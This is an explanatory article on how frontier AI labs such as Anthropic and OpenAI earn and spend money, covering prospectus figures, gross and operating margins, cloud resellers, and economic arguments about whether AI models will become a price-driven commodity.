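# Can a frontier AI lab's revenue survive commoditisation, and why might cloud providers prefer fast, agent-friendly models?

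## How a frontier AI lab makes and spends its money

A frontier lab is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google DeepMind, the part of Google that makes Gemini. Google can fund its models with money from its other businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend on their own sales and on investors.

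Both have grown very fast. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, then $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (TechSpot, 2026). Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Much of what outsiders know about a lab's finances comes from the prospectus for that sale.

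### One request, from the user to the power station

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Labs usually bill by the token, and they charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input). Suppose an engineer at an insurance company asks Claude to find a fault in a billing program. The question and the relevant files come to 40,000 tokens, and Claude writes 4,000 in reply. At illustrative prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the request costs 20 cents for input and 10 cents for output.

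The insurer already rents computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), so it buys Claude through the AWS marketplace rather than directly from Anthropic, and the 30 cents go on its AWS bill. AWS is a middleman between the lab and the final user, and it keeps a fee. Reuters put that fee at about 16 cents in the dollar for 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), so AWS keeps about 5 of the 30 cents. Other middlemen include OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, and Cursor, a code editor built on models from several labs.

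Anthropic now has to run the trained model to answer the request, which is called inference. This takes compute, meaning chips and the data centre capacity to house them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026. That is about 15% of revenue. At that average rate, the engineer's answer costs a little over 4 cents to produce, slightly less than AWS takes for reselling it.

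Some 20 cents remain, and most of that goes on the next model. Training is the work of producing a model in the first place: computers adjust billions of internal numbers, the parameters, until the model performs well. A lab pays for training before it has anything to sell, and pays again for each successor. Kahn puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for research and development at $9.7 billion for the same six months, four times the cost of serving customers. (The figure probably takes in some salaries too. Computing alone on that scale would have swallowed Anthropic's entire costs for the first quarter, going by the other results in the filing.)

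The 4 cents for inference go to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing, storage and related services. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest, and smaller firms such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale specialise in AI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, traces several of Anthropic's large contracts through its suppliers' filings. SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity in two clusters of data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. CoreWeave has a multi-year deal with Anthropic that press reports value at $6.8 billion.

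Data centres and the chips inside them are further down the supply chain. TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that turned to data centres, has signed a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Nvidia sells most AI chips, but Google designs its own with Broadcom's help. Capefearadvisors describes a financing company that bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. The financing company has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The bottom layer is land and electricity, from power producers such as Constellation and Talen.

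| Stage | Specialists | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and land | Constellation, Talen | buyer | buyer | buyer |
| Chips | Nvidia, Broadcom | TPU | Trainium | Maia |
| Data centres | TeraWulf, Digital Realty | own sites | own sites | own sites |
| Cloud | CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale | Google Cloud | AWS | Azure |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI | Gemini | Nova | MAI |
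| Middlemen | OpenRouter, Cursor | resells Claude | resells Claude | resells Claude |

Most of the specialists appear in only one row, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft appear in nearly every row. The insurer's 30 cents can therefore pass through the same company two or three times.

### How labs charge

In the simplest arrangement, a customer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and the lab charges for each token. Revenue therefore depends on the amount of work, and agents have made that amount much larger. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, planning, using software tools and acting over many steps. Each step is a new request that usually includes the earlier steps. If the engineer hands the fault to an agent that makes fifty requests of the size above, the bill rises from 30 cents to $15, before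 any discount for repeated text.

Big customers have multiplied as a result. Anthropic (2026) reported more than 500 customers spending over $1 million a year in February, up from a dozen two years earlier. Rolfes, interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, put the number at more than 1,000 by April and called the income "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and two of them, whom the prospectus does not name, each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025.

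A subscriber instead pays a flat monthly fee to use the model up to some limit, so light users are more profitable for the lab than heavy ones. At 4.4 cents a request, a $20 subscription would cover the inference for about 450 requests like the engineer's, with nothing left for other costs. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* described cheap consumer subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidised products the labs sell. Businesses had noticed the low prices, and data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses, showed that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products went through personal plans in February 2026.

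Labs also sell committed contracts, in which the customer promises a minimum spend over several years and gives up the right to cancel in exchange for a lower price per token. Anthropic has been steering businesses towards these contracts, Kahn reports, and by June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. Its own compute commitments to suppliers are far larger, at $895.4 billion in the amended prospectus, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Much of this kind of spending is take-or-pay, meaning the buyer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

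Cloud marketplaces, which the insurer used, are more a sales channel than a separate way of charging, since the customer usually still pays by the token. They supplied 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). They appeal to large companies that have already vetted AWS, signed a contract with it and set aside a budget, because adding Claude is less trouble than taking on a new supplier.

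Advertising is OpenAI's newest source of income, while Anthropic, the other standalone lab, has so far sold none. 财新网's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026) reported that advertising in ChatGPT reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days, with most advertisers paying by the click or by results. That is less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

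### Anthropic's customers and OpenAI's

Businesses that pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI grew through ChatGPT and its individual subscribers, and people still often call it the consumer company and Anthropic the business one.

That shorthand is now out of date. OpenAI expected to start 2026 with 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses, and to reach an even split only at the end of the year. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said business revenue had already overtaken consumer revenue, according to 网通社's *OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed on 4 November that most revenue now came from business customers, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026), but neither he nor Friar gave an exact percentage.

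The two companies' figures also measure different things. Anthropic's 80% covers businesses that pay by usage, while OpenAI's "business" revenue can include ChatGPT subscriptions that employers buy for their staff. ChatGPT may therefore well still bring in more than half of OpenAI's revenue, even though consumers do not. The difference matters because a company with thousands of employees used to ChatGPT would probably find it harder to switch than one whose software calls a model through an API.

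Comparing the labs' sizes also takes care, because they like to quote a run rate, or annualised revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent month or so to a full year. A fast-growing company's run rate will always look better than its accounts. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's was $80 billion at the end of October. Anthropic booked $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter and made an operating loss, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

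### Value created and value captured

In early December, Constantin reports, Brockman told OpenAI's staff to put near-term revenue ahead of measures such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". He was pointing to an old distinction in economics between the value a technology creates, which is its worth to users minus the cost of providing it, and the value its maker captures, which is the part the maker keeps.

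Take the $15 agent again, and suppose it saves the engineer two hours that would have cost the insurer $120. Inference costs about $2. If V is what the job is worth to the buyer, p the price and c the cost of supply, then

V − c = (V − p) + (p − c)

The left side is the value created, $118. On the right, the insurer keeps $105 and the sellers, Anthropic and AWS, share $13. If a rival offers an equally good agent for $4 and Anthropic matches that price, the value created is still $118, but the insurer keeps $116 and the sellers share $2. The technology is no worse, but Anthropic has lost most of its income from the job and still has to pay for training out of what is left.

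Higher costs can shrink the lab's margin, just as lower prices can. The $2 for inference includes the profits of a cloud provider and a chipmaker, so the lab keeps less if they charge more. AWS could also raise its reselling fee.

AI could transform the economy while the companies that build it earn very little. Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur think this is a real danger for any lab that sells only access to its models. In *Up the Stack*, they expect AI to create enormous value but leave open whether the labs can capture even a small percentage of it. Their examples include airlines, which have benefited businesses of every kind but typically keep 2–4% of revenue as net profit.

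Can a frontier lab keep its share if its models become a commodity, a product that buyers treat as interchangeable and choose by price? And why might a cloud provider prefer a fast, cheap model that runs agents well to the most capable model on the market? The two questions are connected because the companies that rent computers to labs also resell the labs' models and compete with them.

Amazon is the clearest case of a cloud provider whose interests in an AI lab can conflict. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS by April 2036. AWS resells Claude for a fee, while Amazon trains models of its own. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by mid-2026 and was due to own 14.7% of it after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). As a shareholder, Amazon gains when Anthropic charges high prices and keeps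 the profit. But as a cloud provider, it may gain more when models are cheap and customers run agents all day, because those agents also need storage, databases and computing that AWS sells.

Anthropic acknowledges the conflict. According to 龙, it told investors that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms, and that this could affect how much compute they allocate to it and how hard they promote its products.

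## Three profit margins, and what the accounts show

Anthropic's profit margin in the first half of 2026 was 85%, 10% or minus 4%, depending only on which costs you subtract from revenue. All three figures come from the same accounts.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If R is revenue over some period and S is the cost of serving, which for a lab is mostly inference, then

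gross margin = (R − S) / R

This ignores what the lab spent on developing the model. To bring that in, add up one model's revenue and serving costs over the whole time it is on sale, and compare what remains with D, the cost of developing it:

return on a model = (lifetime R − lifetime S − D) / D

A return of zero means the model has just paid for itself. Operating margin, by contrast, covers the whole company over a quarter or a year. It also takes off N, the research spending in that period, and O, which is sales, administration and everything else needed to run the business:

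operating margin = (R − S − N − O) / R

D and N are both research costs. The lab spent D on the model it now sells, and it is spending most of N on models that are not yet on sale. If each model costs several times as much as the one before, N is far larger than D.

A hypothetical lab spent $1 billion developing a model. Over a year it sells $4 billion of access to that model and spends $1.6 billion serving customers. Its gross margin is 60% and its return on the model is 140%. In the same year it spends $3 billion on the next model and $400 million on everything else, so the company loses $1 billion and its operating margin is −25%. Whether that loss should worry investors depends on how well the next model sells.

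Now suppose that a rival brings out something better after four months and every customer leaves. The model has earned $1.33 billion and cost $533 million to serve. The gross margin is still 60%, but the $800 million left over doesn't cover the $1 billion of development, and the return is −20%. The time a model needs on sale to pay for itself is

break-even time = D / (monthly revenue × gross margin)

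which here comes to five months. A high gross margin shortens that time but is no guarantee that the model will last that long.

### Anthropic's first half

| January to June 2026 | $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 100% |
| Cost of revenue | 2.4 | 15% |
| Gross profit | 13.9 | 85% |
| Research and development | 9.7 | 60% |
| Sales, administration and other | 4.9 | 30% |
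| Operating result | −0.7 | −4% |

Kahn took the first two lines and the research figure from the October prospectus, and the operating loss of $693 million comes from Rijo. The $4.9 billion is the total minus the other costs.

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* treats the prospectus as an answer to the many sceptics who had assumed that labs sold tokens at or below cost. The 85% margin is also very new. Cost of revenue rose 135% from the first half of 2025, while revenue rose about fourteenfold. Working backwards gives a cost of roughly $1.0 billion on $1.16 billion of sales in early 2025, a gross margin of about 12%.

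The 10% figure is an adjusted operating margin. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, which excludes share-based pay and several other non-cash charges. The adjusted margin gives a fair idea of whether the business can pay its bills. But paying staff in shares is a cost to existing shareholders because it dilutes their holdings, so the −4% figure is the better guide for them.

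Anthropic also reported a net loss of about $80.7 billion for the half. Nearly all of it came from notes held by investors that convert into Anthropic shares, because accounting rules treat a rise in the value of those notes as a loss to the company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes $72.4 billion to the notes and similar instruments and another $8.8 billion to related agreements. The rise in value took no cash out of the company, and Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half. By the end of September, the nine-month net loss had reached $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

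### What counts as the cost of serving customers

The $9.7 billion for research almost certainly covers salaries as well as computing, because it is more than Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts compute and infrastructure costs at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter. That leaves $8.9 billion for the first half, or 55% of revenue.

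At most $2.4 billion of that compute went into cost of revenue, so at least $6.5 billion went to other things, presumably mostly research.

Counting all compute as a cost of serving customers can make an estimate of gross margin far too low. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026) inferred from compute data that Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter was about 44%. Treating all compute spending in the published accounts as a serving cost gives a similar figure, 52%. Both are far below 85% because most of the compute was used for something other than serving paying customers.

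How a lab splits compute costs between research and cost of revenue is partly a matter of judgement, because it can use the same chips to answer requests in the afternoon and train a model overnight. If Anthropic moved a tenth of its first-half compute costs from research to cost of revenue, its gross margin would drop from 85% to 80%, but its operating margin would not change.

The cloud providers' fee for reselling Claude raises a similar problem. Take a $100 sale through AWS, with a fee of $16 and inference costs of $15. Anthropic has $69 left whatever the accountants do, but there are three ways to report it:

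| Treatment of the $16 fee | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| A sales expense | $100 | 85% |
| Part of cost of revenue | $100 | 69% |
| Never counted as revenue | $84 | 82% |

When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). This rules out the last row for Anthropic and makes its revenue look somewhat larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both companies counted these sales the same way.

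The growth figures suggest that the fee is a sales expense. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of first-half revenue, or $7.8 billion, and a 16% fee on that would be about $1.25 billion. If cost of revenue included the fee, only $1.15 billion would remain for inference, barely more than the whole cost of revenue a year earlier, when sales were one-fourteenth as large. It would be odd for inference costs to have grown so little when Anthropic's total compute bill quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.

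The fee is therefore more likely to be part of the $4.9 billion of other costs, and the 85% to be a margin before resellers take their cut. After the cut, it would be about 78%. That is still high, but the difference matters when comparing the company with a lab that sells mostly through its own website.

### The third quarter

The split between research and serving is partly a choice, so a measure that doesn't depend on it is useful. Anthropic reports one called compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by all spending on compute and infrastructure. The amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, extends the figures to the end of September.

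| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute, $ billion | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | 3.0 | under 0.70 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.40 | −35% |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | 8% |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −3% |

(Tully gives both 0.67 and 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025. The other figures come from Tully, Sacra and Rijo, or follow from theirs by subtraction and division.)

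Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion and its compute spending by $2.2 billion, or about three dollars of extra revenue for each extra dollar spent on compute. Between the second and third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, or about $1.25 for each extra dollar. Some of the extra compute was presumably for research that will pay off later, if at all. Even so, the gap between revenue and compute spending grew much more slowly than it had in the spring.

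Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo quotes the company's two reasons. It took a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity, and without that charge it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. It also rented $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

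That short-term compute was half of the quarter's total. Anthropic has not published the premium it paid for short-term contracts, but if it was 50%, the same capacity on long contracts would have cost $3.3 billion. The $1.7 billion saved would have added ten percentage points to the operating margin.

Nolan reports that the adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, still fell from 19% to 15%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an earlier Bloomberg figure of 11%, from before the amendment. Price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

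Investors still paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the expected range, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion, an annual rate of $10 billion. The valuation was around 150 times that annual figure, so investors were paying mostly for models that Anthropic has yet to build. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy the price was "too rich for our tastes", citing doubts about the company's defences against competitors and the size of its market.

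### OpenAI and the life of GPT-5

OpenAI has filed a draft prospectus confidentially, but the writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Capefearadvisors gives costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, an operating margin of −160%, which means OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in. Nearly half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

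OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was 33%, down from 40% the year before, The Information reported early in 2026. That left OpenAI only about $4.3 billion after serving its customers, to cover some $25 billion of other costs. The 2025 margin may be a poor guide to later years, since Anthropic's gross margin rose quickly from 12% to 85%.

The second measure, the return on a single model, does not appear in any lab's accounts. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, estimated it for GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 in December, so it was the company's flagship model for about four months. Epoch estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion in revenue over that time and spent about $3 billion on inference, leaving a gross profit of about $3 billion. It compared this profit with the roughly $5 billion spent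 on research and development in the four months before the launch.

On those figures, GPT-5 lost 40% of what OpenAI had invested in it, before counting the cost of sales staff or offices. At $750 million of gross profit a month, it would have needed nearly seven months to break even. Epoch assumes a gross margin of about 50%. At the 33% reported for the full year, gross profit would have been only $2 billion, and the loss would have been 60% of the investment.

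How much of the $5 billion belongs to GPT-5 is debatable. OpenAI was also working on other products in those months, which would make the true cost lower, but some of the research behind GPT-5 was done earlier, which would make it higher. GPT-5.2 also probably builds on much of the same work, so charging all of it to GPT-5 makes that model look less profitable than it was and GPT-5.2 more profitable. Still, OpenAI would have to shift $2 billion of the cost elsewhere for GPT-5 to break even.

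A cruder version of the same test is possible for Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, its gross profit was $12.6 billion after subtracting an estimated $1.25 billion for resellers. In 2025, it spent about $7.4 billion on compute for research and customers together. Salaries and the early 2026 research on models released that spring would add to that cost. But the first-half gross profit very probably still covered the cost of developing the models Anthropic was selling.

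Growth made the difference, because Anthropic developed those models when it was much smaller and sold them to a market many times larger. Earning a return on the next models will be harder, because Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter alone was bigger than its bill for all of 2025. If sales level off, a model has to repay a large research budget from revenue not much greater than its predecessor's, and the return could turn negative even if the gross margin stays the same.

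### Could a lab stop training?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that the company would be very profitable if it didn't have to pay for training. People often take remarks like this to mean that a lab in trouble could stop developing models and survive on the income from the one it has.

Anthropic at first looks very profitable before research costs. Removing the $9.7 billion of research from its first-half accounts turns a small loss into an operating profit of $9.0 billion, a margin of 55%. OpenAI's case for being profitable before research costs was weaker even at the time, since its $4.3 billion of gross profit for 2025 would have had to cover all of its sales, marketing and administration.

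The calculation leaves out training but keeps the revenue that depends on it. Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. A lab that stopped training would lose a little more of that work each time a competitor released a model.

It is hard to say how fast that would happen. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow, from 144% in the second quarter to 47%, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. That suggests customers don't all leave as soon as a rival pulls ahead. However, Anthropic was still releasing new models, and customers may have been waiting for the next one, which they would have no reason to do if a lab had announced it would release no more.

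Suppose Anthropic had stopped at the end of September, with revenue of $5.65 billion a month. After inference and resellers' fees it would keep about 77% of that. Other costs, apart from research and those fees, would be about $600 million a month at the first-half rate. The profit it could collect before it started losing money then depends on how quickly revenue falls:

| Monthly fall in revenue | Months in profit | Total profit, $ billion |
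|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 | 52 |
| 10% | 19 | 26 |
| 20% | 9 | 13 |

Even the slowest decline yields only about 3% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors valued the company. So a lab could stop training and make good money for a year or two, perhaps longer, but it would be winding down its business.

The table is also generous in assuming that Anthropic could stop paying for research compute. It has already committed to spend $70 billion in the twelve months from October, slightly more than its revenue at the September rate. As long as computers are scarce, it could probably rent the spare capacity to someone else, maybe even at a profit. But a lab is most likely to want to stop training when demand for AI is weak, and it would then struggle to find anyone to rent the capacity.

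The table also holds the gross margin constant. Part of a research budget goes on making models cheaper to run, and without that work Anthropic might never have raised its gross margin from 12% to 85%. If Anthropic stopped that work, its costs would stay roughly the same while competitors kept cutting theirs, and it would have to accept a lower margin to match their prices.

The claim would hold up much better if every lab stopped training at the same time. No lab would lose customers to a newer model, and each could keep selling its existing models for years. Profits would then depend on whether customers saw any difference between those models and on how many sellers were willing to undercut the rest.

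## The argument that frontier models will become a commodity

A good is a commodity when buyers treat one seller's version as interchangeable with another's, so they choose by price alone. Wheat of a given grade is an example. A flour mill can use a tonne of it from any farm, so if one farmer asks 1% more than the rest, the mill buys from another.

People often call AI models a commodity when they only mean that models are getting cheaper. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and 6 cents in 2024, according to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). But a falling price doesn't show that buyers see no difference between sellers, because even a monopolist may cut its price when its costs fall.

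Having many sellers doesn't make a product a commodity either if what they sell differs, as restaurant meals do. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of models on sale rose from 253 in January 2025 to 651 by December, while the number of developers roughly doubled. These counts don't show whether the models are interchangeable.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the closest thing in this market to a commodity. More than twenty companies host some of these models, and a model's parameters are the same whichever company runs it. But Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that cuts its price by 10% sells only a little over 10% more tokens in the short run, whereas a seller of a true commodity would take nearly the whole market. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and presumably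 many customers don't compare prices every day.

### Two sellers and one price

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described what happens when sellers of an identical product compete on price. Suppose labs A and B sell equally good agents. Buyers want 1,000 jobs done a day and will pay up to $10 for each. Each lab's marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more job, is $2 in inference.

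| A's price | B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $9 | $10 | $7,000 | $0 |
| $9 | $8 | $0 | $6,000 |
| $2 | $2 | $0 | $0 |

When labs A and B both charge $10, they split the market. A can nearly double its profit by cutting its price to $9, because every buyer switches to it. B then undercuts A, and the cuts continue until both charge $2. The price stays there because a lab that charges more loses all its customers, and one that charges less loses money on every job.

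One seller would charge $10, but adding a single competitor wipes out the entire profit, which is why economists call the result a paradox. Companies with large fixed costs do even worse. If each lab also spends $3,000 a day on training, each loses $3,000 a day, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of one more job, which doesn't include training.

In their August 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling model inference comes unusually close to Bertrand's conditions. Their case has five premises:

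1. Frontier models are nearly identical, and buyers can see that they are.
2. The labs' costs are similar.
3. Capacity won't stay scarce, so each lab will be able to serve anyone who wants to buy.
4. Sellers can't keep prices up together.
5. Customers can leave cheaply, since routing tools have removed most of the work of changing from one lab's API to another's.

If all five hold, the price of inference should fall towards the marginal cost of producing tokens, but at least one lab may be able to charge more if any of them fails.

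Narayanan and Kapur predict where the market will settle once bigger training runs stop producing much better models. They regard the present as a transition, so Anthropic's 85% gross margin doesn't refute their argument. They expect the labs to survive by moving into applications.

### How alike are the models?

At least three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have stayed at the frontier, and their models get similar top scores on most benchmarks, which customers can look up. Narayanan and Kapur contrast this with Apple, which avoids advertising specifications, such as gigahertz and megapixels, that buyers could compare with those of a cheaper phone.

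Grogan (2026) goes further, arguing in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open-weight models have reached the frontier too. This overstates their progress, since Epoch AI measurements cited by Nicolas put the best open models four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, a slightly wider gap than before.

Similar scores also don't make two models interchangeable, because the models can fail at different tasks. Demirer and colleagues found that models with comparable scores were the top choice for different kinds of work. When Anthropic released a new model in its Sonnet family, it drew most of its users from older Sonnet models and hardly any from other companies. If buyers saw all models as the same product, a better one at the same price would have drawn users from other companies too.

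Most of that evidence comes from OpenRouter, which handled just under 1% of the inference market according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). OpenRouter is built for switching between models, so its users are probably less attached to any one model than the average customer is, and the real differences may be larger than those in the data.

Economists call a difference between products vertical if everyone agrees which is better, and horizontal if buyers disagree even at equal prices. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) explains that horizontal differences let a company charge more than cost even when its model isn't the most capable on the market.

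A vertical difference is easy to add to the example. Say A's agent does the job better, so that it is worth $12 to the buyer while B's is worth $10. B can't go below its cost of $2, which would leave the buyer $8 better off. A wins the sale as long as it leaves the buyer at least as much, so

A's highest price = B's cost + (value of A's job − value of B's job)

which is $4. A keeps $2 a job, exactly the value of its advantage.

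That advantage depends on the task. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while much weaker models dominated translation and role-play. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority looking for fraud. A better model would help only a little, because officials must still justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. For work like this, two models with different benchmark scores can be worth about the same to the buyer.

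Buyers can't check the quality of some work, such as strategic advice or a legal opinion, even after they receive it. Economists call these services credence goods. Narayanan and Kapur accept that buyers of such work rely on reputation and trust, which weakens price competition. This is hard to reconcile with their first premise, because a company choosing a model to advise its board may know that three models have the same benchmark score and still pay more for the one it trusts.

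Models are closest to a commodity where the buyer can check the result and several models produce an acceptable one. A lot of translation and routine text processing already meets both conditions. More work will meet them each year as cheaper models improve, but frontier models also keep taking on jobs that no model could do before. The commodity share of the work therefore depends on which of these two groups grows faster.

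### Similar costs

Labs learn quickly from one another, and Narayanan and Kapur note that the main advances in training have reached all of them at nearly the same time. They expect inference costs to be even more similar across labs.

At any given moment, though, costs can differ widely. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) compared three software set-ups running the same open-weight model on the same Nvidia chip. The most basic produced about 1,000 tokens a second and the best about 14,000. It also found that Nvidia's newer GB300 systems produce about 17 times as many tokens as the older H100 and cost about 70% more to own, so each token costs roughly a tenth as much.

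All labs can buy new chips and copy software techniques, so cost gaps this wide probably don't last between frontier labs. But smaller gaps still matter when margins are thin. If A's cost fell to $1.50 while B's stayed at $2, A could charge $1.99, take every customer and keep 49 cents a job. B would still earn nothing. Unequal costs therefore help only the cheapest seller. Google is an obvious candidate for that position because it designs its own chips.

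### Sellers that can't serve everyone

Bertrand assumed that each seller could supply the whole market, but the economist Francis Edgeworth considered what happens if it can't. Suppose A and B each have enough compute for only 600 jobs a day. If B charges $2, it sells all its capacity, and 400 buyers still need a supplier. A can charge them $10 and make a profit of $3,200, so it has no reason to match B's price.

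B would now rather charge just under $10, so the labs start undercutting each other again, this time until the price reaches $7.33. At that price a lab makes a profit of $3,200 by selling all 600 jobs, the same as it would make by serving only the 400 leftover buyers at $10, so it raises its price back to $10. Prices keep moving between $7.33 and $10 and never get near $2.

| Jobs each lab can serve | Lowest price in the cycle | Daily profit each lab can count on |
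|---|---|---|
| 500 | $10.00 | $4,000 |
| 600 | $7.33 | $3,200 |
| 800 | $4.00 | $1,600 |
| 900 | $2.89 | $800 |
| 1,000 | $2.00 | $0 |

In the second row, the labs together have 20% more capacity than buyers need, but they still keep most of the profit. They keep gradually less of it as they build more capacity.

Sellers may also stop adding capacity while the price is still above cost. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, Kreps and Scheinkman (1983) showed that if companies first decide how much to produce and then compete on price, they produce less than Bertrand's result implies and charge more than cost. If demand falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $10, two such companies with costs of $2 per unit would charge $4.67, three would charge $4, and ten would charge $2.73.

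Labs fit this description fairly well, because they sign for compute years before they know what they can charge. But if they all sign for too much compute, the same contracts make things worse, because a lab that must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them saves almost nothing by turning work away. It might therefore accept a price well below the full cost of inference.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, thinks compute shortages will protect the labs for some time. Nishball and colleagues argue that no single lab has enough compute to serve the whole market, so any lab with a true frontier model can charge according to what the work is worth. They point out that Anthropic was turning business away in spring 2026 by restricting its coding agent to expensive subscriptions and blocking some outside software. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam,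 Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February and would have added more with more compute.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that every type of AI chip was sold out for short-term rental in early 2026. According to the economist Brad DeLong, the firm expects chips and power to stay scarce through at least 2027.

Narayanan and Kapur don't dispute the shortage, but they expect new data centres and more efficient software to end it. American railways earned investors about 15% a year up to 1860, while demand exceeded capacity, and many went bankrupt after capacity caught up. Labs may also be able to expand before the world has many more chips, by outbidding other users for some of the existing compute. Frontier labs used less than half of all AI compute in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute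 (yet)* (2026).

Outbidding them costs money, though, which weakens the SemiAnalysis argument. A shortage of compute protects the labs from each other and raises the price of AI, but it also raises the price of compute, so much of the benefit can go to whoever owns the chips. A lab keeps the gain only on capacity it rented earlier at the old price. Anthropic didn't have that advantage on the half of its third-quarter compute that it rented at short notice.

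### Keeping prices up together

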